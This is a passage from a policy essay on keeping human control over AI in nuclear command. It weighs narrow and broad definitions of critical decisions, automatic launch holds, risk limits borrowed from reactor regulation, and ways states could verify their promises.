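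Nuclear postures also change. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, who said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. The US government also thinks that China may be moving towards launch on warning. If so, Chinese warning software that once gave leaders useful background could become critical even if the software itself stayed the same. A list of critical actions drawn up only once would miss this, so governments would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed their plans or their software.

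### Too narrow or too broad

A narrow definition covers only the authorisation of nuclear use, and perhaps its execution. The growing consensus that Shanahan described in 2025 was narrow in this sense, since it rejected replacing human judgment with AI in "the authorization or execution" of launches. Governments can easily accept this definition because it mostly describes what they already do. China, for example, could sign a narrow promise without changing its practice. According to AI Frontiers, its "Chairman Responsibility System" gives the authority to launch only to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

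If no leader intends to let a machine make the launch decision, a promise not to do so is too narrow. It doesn't cover what leaders do intend to automate, which is mostly the tools that shape what they believe.

A broad definition would cover all such tools, but it has no obvious limit. In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. Kimball quotes the statement as a sign of how fast AI is entering the work, but it also shows how much a broad promise would cover. Australia, Britain and the United States have tested algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a report that several of those submarines had left port at once could affect a President's judgment in a crisis.

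The broad rule would require too much checking. Suppose a command receives 2,000 machine-written items a day, and checking each one against its sources takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take 500 hours a day, or about 60 people working full time. In practice, a smaller staff would approve most items without reading them closely, which is the kind of merely formal approval the rule was meant to prevent.

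It is more practical to wait until someone wants to use an item before deciding whether it is critical. An item about a Chinese port needs no special check while it sits in a database. If an officer wants to cite it in an attack assessment or a briefing on nuclear options, somebody first has to trace it back to evidence that no language model wrote. Perhaps five of the 2,000 items would reach that point, and checking them would take a little over an hour. During a missile attack there would be no time for this, so the briefer would have to leave out any item that nobody had already checked. The method also works only if disclosure labels from the original report stay attached to the item.

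Approval requirements would still miss some of the influence machines have on leaders. A leader who has read machine-written summaries for a year may have come to see a rival as reckless without any single item being responsible. Nobody has proposed a workable way to make such gradual influence subject to approval, and it may be better to treat it as a problem of how leaders get their news than as part of a nuclear promise.

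Even the broadest of these definitions covers only a state's own decisions, but software can also affect what the other side decides. Klare and Liang imagine a planning program that recommends conventional strikes on enemy command posts without giving enough weight to the fact that those posts also serve nuclear forces. The enemy might take the strikes for the start of an attack on its arsenal. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Su and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones with AI guidance have damaged Russian early-warning radars, aircraft and strategic bombers. A state's promise to keep humans in control of its own nuclear decisions would not cover the software in those drones.

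Actions could be ranked by risk instead of being divided into critical and not critical. Su and colleagues suggest copying the European Union's AI Act, which sorts civilian uses of AI by risk and gives providers heavier duties as the risk rises. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, similarly rates the modelling of ageing warheads as less risky than early warning or decision support, though a badly secured model could still leak weapon secrets. Under such a scheme, routine intelligence might need only a label, attack assessment might need an officer with separate evidence, and the choice to strike would need the President. Governments would still argue about which tier an action belonged to, but less would depend on whether it was called critical.

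### Does stopping a strike need a human?

The American promise of 2022 covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to start it. "Terminate" can mean halting a particular launch because something has gone wrong, or it can mean ending a nuclear war or one side's part in it. Ending a war involves judging what the enemy will do next and which losses to accept, and it is as political as starting one. A program that stopped American strikes because it calculated that further fighting was pointless would be making a decision that belongs to the President.

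Halting one launch is different, and machines already do it. Su and colleagues mention permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right codes. Such a device doesn't need an officer's approval to block a launch. Few people would say it takes control away from humans, because its purpose is to make sure that an authorised human has acted.

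Kimball's "firebreaks" would apply the same check for human approval to newer systems. Klare and Liang would have autonomous weapons switch themselves off if they lose radio contact with their controllers, to reduce the risk of an unintended strike on another country's nuclear forces. In both cases the machine checks a fairly simple fact, such as whether a person has approved or whether the radio link works, and doesn't have to judge whether a war is justified.

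Suppose a machine had to judge whether launch orders rested on false warnings. To use invented numbers, suppose it held back 90% of the orders that did and 1% of those that rested on a real attack. If half of 1,000 orders rested on false warnings, it would hold back about 450 mistaken orders and 5 sound ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 did, it would hold back about 9 mistaken orders and 10 sound ones.

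A mistaken launch is worse than a mistaken hold because it can't be undone, while a person can lift a hold. Lifting it would take time, though, and even thirty seconds would matter to planners who expect warheads to land within minutes. A delay would matter far less for submarines, which can fire hours or days afterwards.

An enemy could also try to trigger the hold with fake data to keep American missiles in their silos. Lin's example of a mechanism that could disable a missile launched by accident has the same problem. It would make an accident less deadly, but an adversary who learned how to operate it could also disable a deliberate strike. Any automatic stop therefore has to depend on something an enemy can't easily fake.

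A government could reasonably let a machine refuse to proceed without a required human approval, and pause when it detects a fault, provided that an authorised person can lift the pause. Only a human should be able to permanently cancel a strike or end a campaign. This is more permissive than the literal American wording, which would be easy to amend.

### May a machine object but not approve?

One appealing rule would let software warn against a launch but never recommend one. A warning program could display "this resembles a sensor fault" but not "this is an attack". People would then get some help with false alarms without a machine pushing them towards war.

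However, a program's silence also carries information. Suppose a program objects to 90% of false alerts and 5% of real ones. It stays silent for 10% of false alerts and 95% of real ones, so by Bayes' rule its silence multiplies the odds of a real attack by 9.5. If a leader in a bad crisis already thinks an alert is as likely to be real as not, the program's silence should raise that estimate to about 90%. The program has not approved anything, but anyone who knows how it works can treat its silence as support.

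Leaving out a "no objections" message would help a little. It would help more to tell officers how often the program has failed to flag false alerts, and to have them record their own view before they learn whether it flagged this one. Officers would still be readier to believe an alert that the program hadn't flagged, and if the program is any good, they should be. The danger is that it may miss a kind of false alarm it wasn't trained on, such as an incident like the moonrise.

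The rule that software may object but not confirm is still worth having for recommendations to strike. If a program objects to an option because it would hit a city that planners meant to spare, a person can check that on a map. Recommending an option involves weighing deaths against military gains, which nobody can check in the same way. For warning data, the rule would do less than it seems to, and it shouldn't reassure anybody that machines have no influence in favour of launching.

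### A risk limit instead of a list

Saltini and Pan would rather regulate the result than list the actions, an approach they borrow from nuclear power. American regulators once told reactor builders which safety features to install. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they put more effort into calculating how likely various accidents were, and the industry asked for rules that set a goal and left the method open. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example of such a rule, a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but the skydiver may use either a ripcord or an automatic device.

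By 1986 the commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material from a reactor should happen less than once in a million years of operation. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest starting with the goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. They suggest quantifying this goal as a limit of one accidental launch in 10 million years.

A limit like this could also help define "critical". Suppose that false attack data appears once every ten years and that three independent safeguards each miss it one time in 100. The risk of an accidental launch is then one in 10 million per year (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), which is exactly the limit. If one of the safeguards is an officer's check and it is replaced with an automatic pass, the risk rises to one in 100,000 per year. The check is critical because removing it makes an accident a hundred times more likely.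 Removing a spelling checker from the same system would not change the risk, so the spelling checker is not critical.

This approach works for any technology, so a Russian system and an American one could meet the same limit in different ways. It would also expose a human check that adds nothing. Saltini and Pan say that without such a limit, promises to keep humans in the loop provide "little more than an illusion of safety".

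The number is much harder to support than the method. A state would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that such launches happen less than once in 10 million years. The estimate would have to come from a model that relies on guesses about how often officers fail. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find they can't calculate the risk with any confidence, or that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself.

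Unlike the promises, a risk limit doesn't require a human decision. It deals with accidental launches, so in principle a fully automatic system could meet it without anybody deciding the particular case. It also wouldn't prevent a deliberate launch based on a program's bad advice, unless the state counted that as an accident. Engineers can use a limit to work out how good the safeguards have to be, but governments would still need a separate rule about which decisions people must make.

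The memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes something more modest and easier to start on, a common method for assessing AI before the United States puts it into nuclear command or warhead work. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up when given data like what it would handle in real use. They would watch officers use it when the officers were tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack it with poisoned training data and hostile inputs, and see how the software and its operators behaved. These tests would supply some of the failure rates that Saltini and Pan need, especially for people, though tired officers in an exercise may not behave like officers who fear an incoming warhead.

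Five defence and energy bodies would write the method, and STRATCOM would apply it with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The memo would also bring that office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, into the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for American nuclear weapons. STRATCOM knows best how crews work, but it would assess tools that its own commanders have asked for. In civil nuclear power, the regulator is separate from the company that runs the reactor, and that separation seems worth copying too.

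More detailed proposals may follow. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and a research group at Berkeley, whose members consider existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot". They plan to list specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the American system, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether they would work there. *AI and Nuclear Command*, a feature in the November 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Today*, also calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

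### Could anyone check?

Lin thinks an international agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Earlier arms control was possible because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but satellites can't detect software. Inspectors inside a command centre wouldn't do much better, because they would have to read the code actually running on its computers, and a determined government could disguise its purpose. Saltini and Pan also see no simple way to verify promises of human control.

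This is convincing for software, but a promise of human control also covers people, rooms and procedures, which are easier to observe. Countries also have less reason to cheat than under a treaty that limits missiles, because secretly removing safeguards mostly endangers the country that does it, whereas secretly building extra missiles gives it an advantage. The exceptions are governments that want a faster response or want their threats to look automatic, though the latter would have to reveal the system for the threat to work.

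States have good reasons to keep some details secret. An attacker who knew a detection threshold could try to stay below it, and one who knew how the military routes launch orders would know what to jam. So the useful question is what states could reveal without helping an attacker.

Nuclear-armed states could begin by listing the actions they consider critical and the kind of official who performs each one. A statement such as "An officer who can see data from a second sensor must confirm every attack assessment" would reveal very little. States could include the list in their national reports to NPT conferences, where France, Russia and the United States all mentioned human control in 2026. The list would prove nothing by itself, but other governments could ask about gaps in it, and each state's own officials would have a definite standard to follow. Su and colleagues propose national declarations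 of this kind, perhaps endorsed by the UN Security Council.

Auditors could check more than foreign governments can. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command, and in Arms Control Today he also calls for independent audits. Auditors with security clearances could read the code, test the operators and publish only whether the system matched the declaration. Foreign governments might not believe another country's auditors, but that country's own legislature could, and it has as much reason to want to know.

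States could also share methods without sharing software. Su and colleagues suggest common ways of assessing AI risks, and compare this with past cooperation on permissive action links. One country can explain how it tests tired operators, or which kinds of false alarm its software tends to miss in simulations, without saying which program it uses. Its description of missed false alarms would have to be fairly general, because a detailed list of weaknesses would be useful to an attacker.

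A government could compute a digital fingerprint of each approved version of the software and deposit it with a third party. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the program, and it doesn't reveal the code. After an incident, auditors could use it to check whether a copy of the program was the approved version. It wouldn't show that the approved program was good, or that the command centre had been running it.

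Physical separation is easier to demonstrate. If a state claimed that its warning computers had no connection to its launch systems, inspectors could in principle trace the cables. But the state would have to let them into a very sensitive building, and someone could connect the systems after they left. A state could also evade a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues note that the ban might have to include every autonomous vehicle able to carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, because a state could otherwise call its nuclear drones conventional.

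Behaviour is the most visible of all. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on how their ships and aircraft should act near each other at sea, and in 1989 on avoiding dangerous military activities. Each could see whether the other complied. Su and colleagues think similar rules could cover provocative uses of AI-enabled systems, with hotlines for explaining incidents. Such rules would apply to drones that approach missile bases or follow submarines, but not to what happens inside a warning centre.

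A demonstration might be the best available evidence of what a government means by human control. The government could invite foreign officers to a mock warning centre, feed it invented data containing a false alarm, and let them watch the crew. The visitors would see whether an officer could consult a second source, how long that took, and whether the alert changed when the officer rejected it. The real centre might work differently, but the visitors would still learn what the host government counted as human control, and they could ask to repeat the exercise with a false alarm of their own choosing.
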